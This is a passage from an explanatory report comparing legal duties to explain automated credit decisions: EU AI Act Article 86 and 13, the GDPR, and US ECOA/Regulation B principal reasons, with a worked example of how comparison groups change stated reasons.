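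It is less clear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies. The article belongs to a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that such provisions took effect on 2 August 2026. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Read literally, the exemption covers lenders as well as providers. A person refused credit today may therefore have a right that she cannot yet enforce, and may never have one against a lender that keeps its old model. If the right already applies, lenders must provide explanations 16 months before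 their suppliers must give them the information needed to write them.

It is also unclear how much detail "main elements" requires. A lender might write, "Our officer considered a computer-generated score based on your income and debts." This describes the system's role and names two elements, but the applicant could not tell how either affected the result.

The consumer organisation BEUC wants official guidelines to require more. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the GDPR ruling should guide the reading of Article 86, since both laws use the word "meaningful" and serve similar purposes. BEUC would judge an explanation by whether the recipient can use it to recognise a breach of her rights and complain about it. She might need to know whether anyone had properly tested the system, or whether a human had effective oversight of it. The doctors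 and teachers interviewed by Mansi and colleagues also wanted such facts. BEUC's test would move Article 86 from the access condition towards the pragmatic view, but it is only a proposal.

### Principal reasons in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled refused credit applicants to specific reasons since 1976, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender normally has 30 days to notify the applicant, and must either give the principal reasons or tell her she can ask for them. The lender cannot simply say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

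The official commentary on the regulation describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose the reasons. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with other people's and picks the factors on which she fell furthest behind. The lender can compare her with all applicants or with those who only just passed.

The choice of comparison group can change the reasons the lender gives. The average applicant to the invented lender earns £34,000 and owes £5,000. Compared with that average, the refused applicant is 4 points behind on income and 6 behind on debt, the same figures as her SHAP values, so the lender would cite debt first. But suppose that applicants who only just pass earn £40,000 and owe £10,000 on average. Compared with them, she is 10 points behind on income and 4 ahead on debt, so the lender would cite only her income. Both letters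 would follow an accepted method, but the second would not indicate that paying off £3,000 of debt would have been enough for her to pass.

A Senate committee hoped in 1976 that refused applicants would learn where and how their credit fell short. That aim is pragmatic, but the commentary does not require lenders to describe how or why a factor counted against someone. Giving "length of employment" as the reason can be enough. An applicant would probably think this meant she had not been in her job long enough, and she would be wrong if the model lowers the scores of people who have stayed too long. Barocas and colleagues examine other assumptions of this kind.

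The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, issued guidance in 2022 and 2023 on lenders that use complex algorithms. In its view, a lender cannot excuse vague reasons by saying that it does not understand its own model, or tick the nearest reason on a standard form if that reason is inaccurate. The guidance does not bind lenders and the Bureau can withdraw it, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act itself, so only Congress could abolish it. The changes to Regulation B that the Bureau proposed in November 2025 dealt mainly with discrimination and left the duty in place.

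### Four duties side by side

| Rule | Audience | What is enough | Closest view | Possible explanation of little use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR right to meaningful information | Person subject to an automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied, in a form she can follow | Access condition, plus truth | "You would have succeeded with an income of £90,000" |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Person who considers herself harmed by a decision that used a high-risk system | The system's role and the decision's main elements | Access condition | "Our officer considered a score based on your income and debts" |
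| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployer, such as a lender | Enough to interpret the output and use it appropriately | Pragmatic | SHAP values that a loan officer misreads |
| US principal reasons | Person refused credit | Specific and accurate main reasons | Pragmatic in aim | "Length of employment" |

None of these rules follows the ontic view. The expert in Vienna came closest when he asked for the formula and every value in it, but he wanted them so that CK could understand and challenge her score.

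The rules also describe a good explanation but don't expressly require anyone to test it on readers. A judge deciding whether a letter is intelligible will usually rely on her own reading. Xuan, Small and colleagues found that people who understood an explanation were no better at noticing what it left out, so a judge could find a letter intelligible even if it leaves many applicants with the wrong idea of what to do next. A regulator could check for this by giving sample letters to a few hundred people and asking them which changed applications the lender would approve.
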